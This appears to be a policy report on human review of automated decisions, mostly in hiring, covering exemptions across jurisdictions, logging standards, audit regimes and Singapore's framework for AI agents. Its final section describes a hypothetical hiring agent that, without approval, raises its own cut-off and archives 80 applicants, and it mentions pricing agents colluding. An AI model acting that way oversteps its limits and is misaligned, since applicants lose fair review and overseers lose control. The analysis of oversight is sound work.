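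- detecting departures from past decisions, such as flagging marks that differ from a recruiter's usual ones, as long as the software doesn't replace or influence her assessment without proper human review
- a preparatory task, such as translating applications

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict their performance at work. The ranking software does this, so it is high-risk for Anna, Ben and Clara, and its provider can't call the ranking "preparatory" on the ground that a recruiter makes the decision.

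This exemption is harder to abuse than Korea's because a provider knows what task its software performs but can only guess how carefully each customer's recruiters work. But it gives Clara's employer no credit for her 13 hours.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before sale and show them to an authority on request. The original Act also required the provider to register the system in an EU database. In its draft of the 2026 amendments, the Commission proposed ending this requirement, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust. Their objection is persuasive, because an authority can't ask for a provider's reasons if it doesn't know that the provider has claimed the exemption.

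### Data protection law: only "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "solely" automated decisions, but EU data protection authorities say that adding a nominal reviewer isn't enough to escape it. Their 2017 guidelines, quoted in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), require involvement that is "not a token review". UK statute now has a similar test, which treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anna's rejections would be solely automated under both tests, and Clara's probably would not.

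Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the UK's four safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. Suppose Clara wanted to interview an applicant but changed her mind on seeing a score of 41. Under these rules, that applicant has no right to learn about the score or contest it, while everyone Anna rejected has those rights.

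Public authorities already have a duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding, and Huq thinks it could fill part of the gap. The duty dates from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which an English council wanted to keep its grammar schools and the education minister ordered it not to, because he doubted that it could select the pupils in time. He lost partly because he hadn't found out whether it could. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as check the facts of the case.

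No court has to accept this extension, and the duty is weak anyway. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. They would probably fault an official who asked nothing about the system, but not one who relied on the provider's brochure. The duty also binds public authorities but not private employers.

Even when a system falls outside Article 22, the GDPR still requires Clara's employer to process data lawfully, keep it accurate and be able to demonstrate that it does so.

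### Canada: no exit for assisted decisions

If Clara worked for a Canadian federal department, the directive would still apply to the software despite her careful review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat applies the directive to any system that gives an official a score, recommendation or summary during the decision. If a system scores Level III, the department may have to add a human decision, but adding one doesn't exempt a system from being scored.

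Departments therefore have to assess some fairly modest tools, such as one that summarises a client's file for the official who decides on eligibility. This adds real work, but a tool with little impact should end up at Level I, where the duties are light. Canada can thus avoid burdening low-risk tools heavily without exempting every system that has a human reviewer.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

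Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another firm's employee act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in its SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given her a poor credit rating. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

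The German court hearing her case saw that this could leave her with no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain its formula because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the formula because it didn't have it. The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in protection and let companies get around Article 22. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA would then need one of Article 22's exceptions to calculate the score.

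In a letter to the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government interprets this as applying even when a person makes the final decision. However, the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A lender that often approves people with poor scores might not be drawing strongly on those scores.

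The ruling could reach a provider of hiring software if employers reject nearly everyone it scores below 55. It fits best where the provider calculates the scores on its own account, as SCHUFA did. If the employer runs the software itself, there is no third party, and the only question is whether its recruiter was really involved in the decision.

The CJEU did not say what rate of agreement counts as drawing strongly. The rate alone can mislead, because a careful recruiter with accurate software will also agree with it most of the time. Clara's notes allow a better test. Suppose she first wanted to interview 40 of the 300 people on the rejection list. If she gives up 36 of them after seeing the scores, she has deferred to the software in 90% of the cases where she initially disagreed with it. If she gives up eight, she has deferred in 20%, and the score looks like one consideration among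 several. Her final decisions match the rejection list in 99% of cases in the first example and 89% in the second, a much smaller difference.

### Selecting cases for a person to examine

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies need no special legislation to select cases by automated risk scoring if a human reviewer then examines those cases meaningfully. According to the Dutch government's summary of this advice, the person whose case was selected may face consequences only after that examination.

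This is sensible for a fraud tool, because an official looks at the people it marks as suspicious. Hiring software usually works the other way round, sending the favoured 100 applicants to a recruiter while nobody looks at the people it marks down. Ben's method, like the fraud tool, directs human attention to the people who stand to lose.

### Three tests of meaningful involvement

The UK Information Commissioner's Office gives the most precise test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the authority and discretion to change the decision. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and must consider the data and factors behind the decision. These requirements apply to every decision about a person,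 so spot checks are not enough. The employer should also record how the reviewer was involved.

A person who only designed the system doesn't count as a human reviewer, so Anna's employer couldn't rely on the manager who chose the cut-off of 55. A system that applies a simple rule that a person set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision. Software that rejects applicants for a driving job if they have no driving licence might also fall outside the rules.

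The ICO also applies its test to recruitment, in a case study in *Meaningful human involvement*. Software marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager concentrates on the green ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject them. One hiring round can therefore include both solely automated decisions and ones with meaningful human involvement, and the lowest-scoring candidates are the most likely to get the automated kind.

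The draft was not yet final in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The statutory code due to follow will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account.

The Dutch authority published its own guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* divides the guidance into people, technology, process and governance. Reviewers should consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used, which the ICO's list does not expressly require. A recruiter who only rereads the fields the software scored would not meet this standard. The authority also asks for a manageable workload, an interface that counters automation bias, real power to override the algorithm, and monitoring of how often reviewers do so.

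In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which lists working arrangements for EU institutions. These include a maximum workload per shift, a record of every override, and regular tests of how reviewers decide without the system. More than one person should independently review decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. The EDPS also suggests auditing a sample of logs, for example 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

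The EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance, so ticking every box wouldn't prove that an institution is outside the rules on automated decisions. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed. This creates a difficulty for rules that exempt systems with meaningful human review, because the worse the software is, the more a reviewer will change and the more meaningful the review will look.

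Anna fails all three tests. Clara does well on all of them if she has the authority and training and looks beyond the scored fields. Ben meets much of the ICO's test for the people he rejects, but not for the 100 whose applications he never reads. If the number of interviews is fixed, this also affects the rejected applicants, because Ben can't tell whether applicant 212 is better than the person ranked 97th, whose application he hasn't read.

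| Rules | Anna confirms in 30 seconds | Ben reads only the rejected files | Clara judges before seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Probably high-impact | Unclear | Generally not high-impact |
| EU AI Act | High-risk, because the software profiles people | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK rules | Solely automated | Rejections probably outside the rules; automatic passes solely automated, but perhaps not significant | Probably outside the rules, unless she nearly always gives way to the score |
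| Canada, for a federal department | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Rewarding real review

The argument for these exemptions is that human review is expensive and organisations need a reason to pay for it. If Clara's employer had the same duties as Anna's, it might decide that 30 seconds of review was enough. Exemptions also keep the rules from burdening harmless uses. A firm that uses software to put CVs into one format shouldn't have to keep technical documents for ten years just because the CVs belong to job applicants.

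The ICO openly accepts this trade-off. Employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about a candidate, or automate the decisions and provide the safeguards. Someone whose application Clara has read arguably has less need for the right to request a human review than someone Anna rejected.

The size of the reward depends on the duties an organisation escapes. In the UK it may be too small to matter, because 30 requests for review, at 15 minutes each, would take less time than Clara spends reading. In Korea it is larger, because the provider escapes five duties. But if nobody checked, Anna's 30 seconds would earn the same reward as Clara's 13 hours, so a larger reward would encourage sham reviews as well as proper ones.

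### Nominal review and missing records

There is evidence that employers are too quick to treat their tools as exempt because a human is involved. The ICO worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO found that in practice they were making solely automated ones. It often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. The employers took part voluntarily, so less careful firms may well do worse.

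Nominal human review also casts doubt on official figures for automated decision-making. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that true automation is rare because people stay involved. But its own findings in recruitment suggest that some of this involvement is nominal.

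The more serious problem is that a false claim of meaningful human review can remove the evidence that would disprove it. An employer that believes Anna's clicks count as meaningful review won't tell applicants that software rejected them or offer them a way to contest it. That gives applicants little reason to complain and the regulator little reason to investigate. In Korea, a provider that classifies its software as not high-impact must keep the assessment behind that conclusion, but not the five years of proof about supervision and safeguards that could show the conclusion was wrong.

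Regulators can still discover inadequate human review, and the penalty can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Drivers who lose their accounts know that something has happened and can compare their experiences, which is harder for a rejected applicant who has only an email that looks like any other rejection.

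Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027. Authorities will need evidence of what recruiters actually did, and an employer that thought Article 22 didn't apply may not have kept any.

Legislators could relax some rules for systems with real human review and still preserve that evidence. Clara's employer, for example, could be excused from offering a second human review, since a person has already judged every application. It would still have to tell applicants that software ranked them and record how the recruiter reached each decision. The ICO's draft advice to record human involvement would partly achieve this. If the records included review times and overrides, Anna's employer would have to explain how she reviewed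 300 people in 30 seconds.

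## Whether records and audits let outsiders check an AI system

A log of review times would expose Anna's 30-second approval only if someone outside her company could read it. To reconstruct a decision, that person needs the system's inputs, the versions of the model and its data, and the settings used. They also need the output, the system's confidence in it, who reviewed it and what the reviewer did, and the time of each step.

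### One rejected applicant in the log

Suppose Anna's employer uses the three-factor software from the Lyon example, which missed an applicant's two years as a "shift lead". She is applicant 212, and a full log entry for her might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | CV file 212 and its digital fingerprint; test result 70 |
| Facts extracted from the CV | 4 years' relevant experience; 0 years supervising staff |
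| Model version | Ranking model 4.2 |
| Data version | Training set of September 2027 |
| Settings | 5 points per year of experience, 15 per year of supervision, 0.3 × test result; cut-off 55 |
| Output | Score 41, placed on rejection list |
| Confidence | 96% for experience, 58% for supervision |
| Time of scoring | 11 January 2028, 17:05:12 |
| Reviewer and action | Recruiter A-07 opened the list of 300 names at 17:40:00 and confirmed it at 17:40:30, without opening application 212 |
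| Email sent | 17:41:02 |

With this entry, the applicant's lawyer can redo the sum and confirm the software's arithmetic. He can also find the missing two years by comparing the extracted facts with the CV. The confidence figure strengthens her case, because the software gave only 58% confidence to its finding on her supervisory experience and nobody checked it. The two times in the reviewer's row also make it hard for the employer to claim that a recruiter considered her application.

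An investigator could check the entry by running the CV again, but she would need model 4.2, which the provider may have deleted when version 5 came out. If the employer had used a general chatbot to rank the CVs, she would also need the exact instructions it received. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so even the same instructions might produce a different score, such as 44, the second time.

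The employer could also have altered the entry. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the CV file, would reveal a later change to the CV, and the same technique can protect the log. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, a changed entry 212 will no longer match the fingerprint stored in entry 213. But an employer that controls the whole log can recalculate all the later fingerprints, so this protects outsiders only if someone else holds a copy of the latest one.

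A single entry, even a perfect one, can't show whether the ranking is biased. To find the earlier gap between men and women in the top 100, an auditor would need all 400 entries and a record of each applicant's sex. Even 400 entries are too few to judge small groups reliably, because one applicant can change the result. If 30% of the largest group pass and 4 of 20 minority applicants do, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.67, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. If one more minority applicant passed, the ratio would be 0.83, which meets the rule.

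The entry also doesn't show whether supervisory experience predicts success in this job, or whether the provider chose sensible examples of good employees when it built the model. If those answers exist, they are in the provider's file on the model.

### What the draft logging standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but doesn't list what hiring software must log. Two draft standards are supposed to supply that detail: prEN 18229-1, the logging part of the series that includes DIN's draft on human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that the European standards body CEN circulated as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard contains the technical specification and the European one connects that specification to the Act.

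prEN 18229-1 defines traceability narrowly for Article 12. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". A provider could arguably satisfy this with a log showing that version 4.2 was running and that the employer used it to rank job applicants. That log wouldn't explain why an applicant received a particular score, and the definition doesn't mention applicants or their lawyers among the people who need to know.

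The international draft comes closer to a full entry. CEN's text lists what an entry can include: a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. It gives a user's override as an example of an event. These components are optional, but firmer rules require providers to log events in relation to inputs or outputs, and to choose which events to log according to risk.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the information that the international draft requires. Much of it concerns errors, such as their codes and severity, failed operations and recovery steps. This would help an engineer find out why the software crashed. But the software that missed the "shift lead" years never crashed, so an engineer may have seen no error to record. The draft does list automated detection of unwanted bias and interventions by human overseers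 as triggers for logging, which would be more useful to applicants if the provider had built in a bias monitor.

Both drafts tie logging to risk. Under CEN's text, risk determines which events the system should detect, which are relevant and which it should record. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for these choices. An authority could therefore ask why the provider logs crashes but not scores, and expect a written reason.

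In prEN 18229-1, the provider sets a level of traceability by answering questions about the harm that could occur. The first is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be longer than the six-month minimum in Article 19. A rejected applicant who learns about the software only after the employer has filled the post has a good argument that her log should still exist. But the provider answered the question before she applied, and it may have written that the harm is reversible because rejected applicants can apply elsewhere.

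A provider that hasn't thought of a hazard won't log the events that would reveal it. The international standard acknowledges in its introduction that people can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and prEN 18229-1 includes a section on continually reassessing the choice. Their definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't happen. A provider using this definition could log every rejection for which no recruiter opened the application.

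### When the standards will arrive

Neither standard is final. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for public enquiry. The standards' catalogue entries give publication dates of 14 June and 30 May 2027, about six months before the Act's high-risk duties begin. Those dates may slip. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed April and August 2025 deadlines for the whole set of standards. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

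To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. They would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a trade union had asked the drafters to require a record of every applicant's score, and the logging standard skipped the vote, providers could follow the first version without keeping those records. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. An incomplete standard in 2027 is probably more useful to providers than a better one in 2029.

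Outsiders also have trouble following how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness in the work of the organisations that draft the standards.

### Privacy, storage and security

Storage is a weak reason to keep sparse logs when the decisions consist of text. If each entry takes two kilobytes, records for all 400 applicants fit into less than one megabyte. At the same size per entry, Grab's system, which makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, would produce about 14 gigabytes a day, or a little over five terabytes a year, which a large company can easily afford to store. Storage is a better reason to limit logging for cameras and driverless cars, whose raw inputs are far larger. CEN's text also warns that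 logging adds complexity and can slow the system down.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A file of 400 applicants' CVs, test results and scores, and perhaps their sex and ethnicity, would be valuable to a thief, and a leak would embarrass the people in it. Most of them never got an interview and may not want the employer to keep their details for years so that somebody can audit its software.

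An employer can reduce the privacy risk by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. It can keep sex and ethnicity in another file, so that an auditor can calculate pass rates by group but a recruiter can't look up an individual. If it destroyed the key to protect privacy further, the logs could still help to detect bias against a group, but the employer could no longer find the entry of an applicant who wanted to contest a decision.

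Swiss data protection rules restrict access to some logs by purpose. According to the FDPIC, Switzerland's data protection commissioner, certain logs must identify who processed personal data, how and when, and who received it. Organisations must keep these logs for at least a year, separate from the main system. Only people who check data protection or security may see them, and only for that work. Such a log could show that a recruiter never opened an application, but a union investigating discrimination might not be allowed to use it.

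The international draft has a similar restriction. According to VDE's summary, a third party may receive logs only if it has permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and deletion when it no longer needs them. A large audit firm can meet these conditions, but a rejected applicant probably can't. This is a good reason to let a regulator or an auditor examine the full log, and to give the applicant only her own entry.

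### What an audit needs

CEN's text defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Under this definition, a company can audit itself, a customer can audit its supplier, or an independent organisation or government agency can conduct the audit. An employer can include the right to audit the provider in its contract for the hiring software. The applicant has no contract with the provider, so she depends on a law that requires an audit or a regulator that orders one.

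Governments differ on when an outsider gets in. Singapore reserves audits of the algorithm for cases where a regulator asks, while Canada requires peer review before launch from Level II upwards. The result also depends on what the auditor may examine:

| Access | What an auditor of the hiring software could check |
|---|---|
| The provider's documents | Whether the provider reports a bias test, and how it ran the test |
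| The log, with applicants' sex recorded separately | Whether men and women pass at similar rates, and how long reviews take |
| Permission to submit test CVs | Whether "shift lead" and "supervisor" earn the same score |
| The model and its training data | Whether the provider trained the model mostly on men's careers |

An auditor who sees only the documents has to trust the provider about nearly everything that matters to an applicant. Letting the auditor submit test CVs is often the best trade-off, because the tests can reveal the "shift lead" fault in minutes without disclosing the provider's formula or anyone's personal data.

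The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who gives a client a failing result may lose next year's fee, but rarely faces a penalty for passing a bad system. A regulator could weaken this incentive to pass clients by assigning auditors and collecting the fee itself, though companies could then no longer pick an auditor who knows their product.

### New York City's hiring audits

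Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, but the employer or the provider can pay for the audit.

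The law requires the auditor to compare selection rates by sex and by racial or ethnic group, much as in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no pass mark. This law allows an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men to publish that figure and keep using the tool, although the figure could help someone sue for discrimination under older laws.

The method of calculation can also change the result. For a tool that only scores people, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 110 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women in the earlier example score above it, the rates are 55% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.82. At the employer's actual cut-off, the top 100, the ratio was 0.67. The same scores therefore pass the four-fifths rule under the city's method but fail it at the cut-off that affects applicants.

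Employers can also share an audit based on pooled data, provided that they contribute their own data or have never used the tool. Pooling provides more data on small groups, but it can hide a disparity at one employer. If 49 employers select men and women equally, at 25%, and a fiftieth of the same size selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the pooled ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.99, while the fiftieth employer's own ratio is 0.67.

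In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell it from an employer that uses no software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It is the same problem as Anna's 30 seconds, except that in New York the claim of human judgement removes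 the audit that might have tested it.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools are fair or, as Wright and colleagues suggest, that employers' discretion affects which results the public sees. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to conclude, perhaps on legal advice, that the law doesn't cover its tool.

The city's enforcement did little to change this calculation. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about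 hiring tools.

The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year could cost an employer over $500,000. But an employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to worry about the fines.

The law still produced 18 public audits that might not otherwise exist, and it gave researchers specific disclosures to look for. A stricter version could require every employer above a certain size to state publicly whether it uses software to rank applicants and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, to explain why. The 373 employers that published no audit would then have to give an answer that outsiders could check.

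### Auditors for the most capable models

Lawmakers have since turned to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Unlike New York's employers, these companies are few and well known, so a missing audit should be easy to notice.

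The federal government has agreed on an earlier date with six companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, so a company that misses the date would not be breaking the law.

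Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A company that has to choose an auditor before it knows the standards can't easily judge who is competent to apply them, though the auditors could spend January learning how each company works.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal, lists ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in 2025 for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. A management system is a company's set of policies and procedures, so such an audit can establish that a developer reviews its models for danger before release, but not that the models are safe. An international framework for assessing AI systems themselves, ISO/IEC 42007, and a European one, prEN 18285, were still in development in July 2026.

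Even a finished standard may let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft standard in CEN's *AI Risk Management* requires providers to set objective criteria for the risks they will accept but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The provider of the hiring software could decide to accept wrongly rejecting up to 30% of the applicants who deserve an interview. An auditor who measured 25% would have to report that the software met its criterion. An auditor of a frontier developer would probably start with the developer's own published safety framework and might have the same problem, with much larger possible harms.

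### Auditing before the criteria exist

Critics of early audits can argue that audits without agreed criteria only reassure people. An employer that reads "independently audited" in a sales brochure will probably assume that the software met some standard. If the auditor only confirmed that the provider followed its own procedures, the employer may check the software less carefully than it would have without an audit. New York's published audits support this worry, since almost all the ratios they report are good.

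The opposing argument is that audit criteria develop through practice, and that waiting for perfect criteria means no audits happen in the meantime. British law made company audits compulsory in 1900, about 70 years before the accounting profession began to issue formal standards. Auditors of hiring tools have already exposed a choice between comparing scores at the median and at the cut-off, which few legislators would have foreseen. The logging standard's drafters similarly conceded that people learn what to record by running a system.

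Auditors learn from one another only if they can see one another's work. Suppose ten auditors test the same hiring software and each publishes its method, data and result. If four find a ratio of 0.67 and six find 0.82, a regulator can work out that the six used the median and decide which calculation the law should require. But if the four employers with bad results keep them private, the regulator sees only six audits that agree and has no reason to change anything.

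Publishing audit results therefore matters more at this stage than having a complete set of criteria. Full reports on frontier developers could reveal security weaknesses or explain how to misuse a model, so some details would have to go only to a regulator. A public summary could still describe what the auditor had access to, which tests it ran, what it would have counted as a failure and whether it found one. If the auditor couldn't name any result that would have counted as a failure, it would have to say so in the summary.

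## Whether human approval can keep pace with AI agents

An auditor can test the ranking software fairly easily because it makes one kind of decision, a score for each applicant. An AI agent is software that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, such as searching the web, editing files or sending emails. If the employer replaced its ranking software with an agent that ran the whole hiring round, the agent would advertise the ten posts, read the 400 applications, answer applicants' questions, book interviews and update the personnel records. A rule that a person must approve "the decision" would be hard to apply because each applicant's result would depend on dozens of smaller steps.

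### Harm from harmless-looking steps

The agent checks the recruiters' calendars and finds only 20 free interview slots. It raises the cut-off so that 20 applicants pass instead of 100, moves the others to an archive folder and closes the vacancy. The personnel system then emails everyone in the archive, as it always has. A reviewer would probably approve any one of these steps on its own, but together they reject 80 people whose applications a recruiter would otherwise have read.

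Errors also add up over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 39% of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.99^50). It might correct some of these mistakes, but an early one can also spread to later steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads it to order far too much or too little in later steps.

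Agents can cause harm together even when no single agent does anything wrong. IMDA warns that pricing agents at rival companies could monitor each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. A manager who approved each price change at one company would see nothing unusual.

Human approval of every step would therefore miss some of the harm and remove most of the reason for using an agent. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agents' work "becomes impractical at scale".

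### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA published the current edition, version 1.5, on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Like the 2020 framework, it is guidance for organisations that deploy AI, with no penalty for not following it.

IMDA wants organisations to limit an agent's powers before they consider approvals. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and the person it works for can't give it more access than she has. The employer might let the hiring agent read applications but not delete them. IMDA prefers to have the surrounding system enforce these limits rather than rely on the agent to follow written instructions. Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, so that the log shows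 which agent acted and for whom.

A person should approve certain actions in advance. IMDA's examples include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as making payments or sending communications, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

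On a plain reading, the 300 rejection emails would need approval because they are communications. But in the calendar example, the agent only moves files, and the older personnel system sends the emails. The employer would be safer requiring approval before any program changes an applicant's status to "rejected".

IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and clear, since few people can judge an action from pages of raw logs. But the agent may write the request itself. If it overlooked applicant 212's two years as a "shift lead", the request will omit them too, and a recruiter who reads only the request can't notice the mistake.

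Organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long reviews take, to check that reviewers are assessing the actions before approving them. Anna's confirmation of 300 rejections in 30 seconds would stand out immediately in these records. The 2020 framework described when to put a person in the loop but gave much less guidance on checking whether that person was exercising any oversight.

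The technical controls include testing agents on whole tasks before launch and checking that they ask for approval when they should. After launch, organisations should introduce agents gradually and monitor them. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should halt the agent until a person has looked at it. Singapore's Government Technology Agency gave its coding agents to its own employees for use on non-critical systems before extending them to other agencies.

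Users also have responsibilities. Organisations should tell them what an agent can do, what data it can access and whom to contact if it goes wrong, and should train employees who work with agents. IMDA worries that staff will lose basic skills as agents take over junior work. For example, a recruiter who hasn't read a CV for two years may struggle to judge an agent's shortlist, or to take over when the agent breaks down.

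But IMDA also suggests that organisations might ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides. An organisation could use that request to blame a user for an error the user had no practical way to find, much as Detroit's police chief blamed his investigators.

### From rating a system to rating its actions

Singapore's 2020 matrix helps an organisation choose an overall level of oversight for a decision. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, presents the new framework as building on the 2020 one. In practice, the unit of assessment is now the individual action, because the same agent may need approval for one action and not for the next. Reversibility, which was in a footnote in 2020, is now one of the main factors.

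IMDA's case study of Dayos, a Singapore automation company, describes its use of an agent to handle internal IT support requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
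- About 30%, such as correcting links between systems, need an engineer's approval before the agent acts.
- About 10%, such as security changes, stay entirely with people.

The last group avoids a weakness in the 2020 framework, which let organisations treat the difficulty of human review as a reason to reduce it. An organisation can also respond by not giving the task to an agent.

One approval can also cover a batch of actions. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director authorises the payroll agent before each monthly run and caps the total transfer. The system blocks anything outside those limits. This takes the director far less time than approving each salary, though a cap on the total wouldn't by itself reveal that two employees had received each other's pay.

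In recruitment, the software company X0PA keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection. It also trains recruiters to expect agents to misread unusual careers, the kind of mistake that kept applicant 212 from getting an interview. These are the companies' own accounts, and IMDA gives no figures for how many errors their reviewers catch. Organisations also still rate their own risks, so an employer that classed rejections as reversible could leave them to the agent.

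### Guidance in other countries

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance on AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the guidance tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs and to strengthen controls as autonomy grows. It also tells them not to rely on safety features built into the model. The centre plans to replace the interim guidance with formal guidance.

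Financial regulators have also moved quickly. A global financial watchdog has called for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to an October Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). In November, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that France's data protection authority has published a note on agents and data protection.

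Singapore's IMDA framework covers any organisation that deploys agents, so it is broader than the cyber security and financial guidance. Its advice on triggers is similar, though, and neither the framework nor the guidance relies on a person approving everything.

### How many reviewers one agent needs

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. In the table, a reviewer spends eight hours a day on reviews, with no breaks.

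| Share of actions needing approval | Reviews a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 66.7 | 8.3, so nine people |
| 10% | 200 | 6.7 | 0.8, so one person |
| 1% | 20 | 0.7 | One person for 40 minutes |

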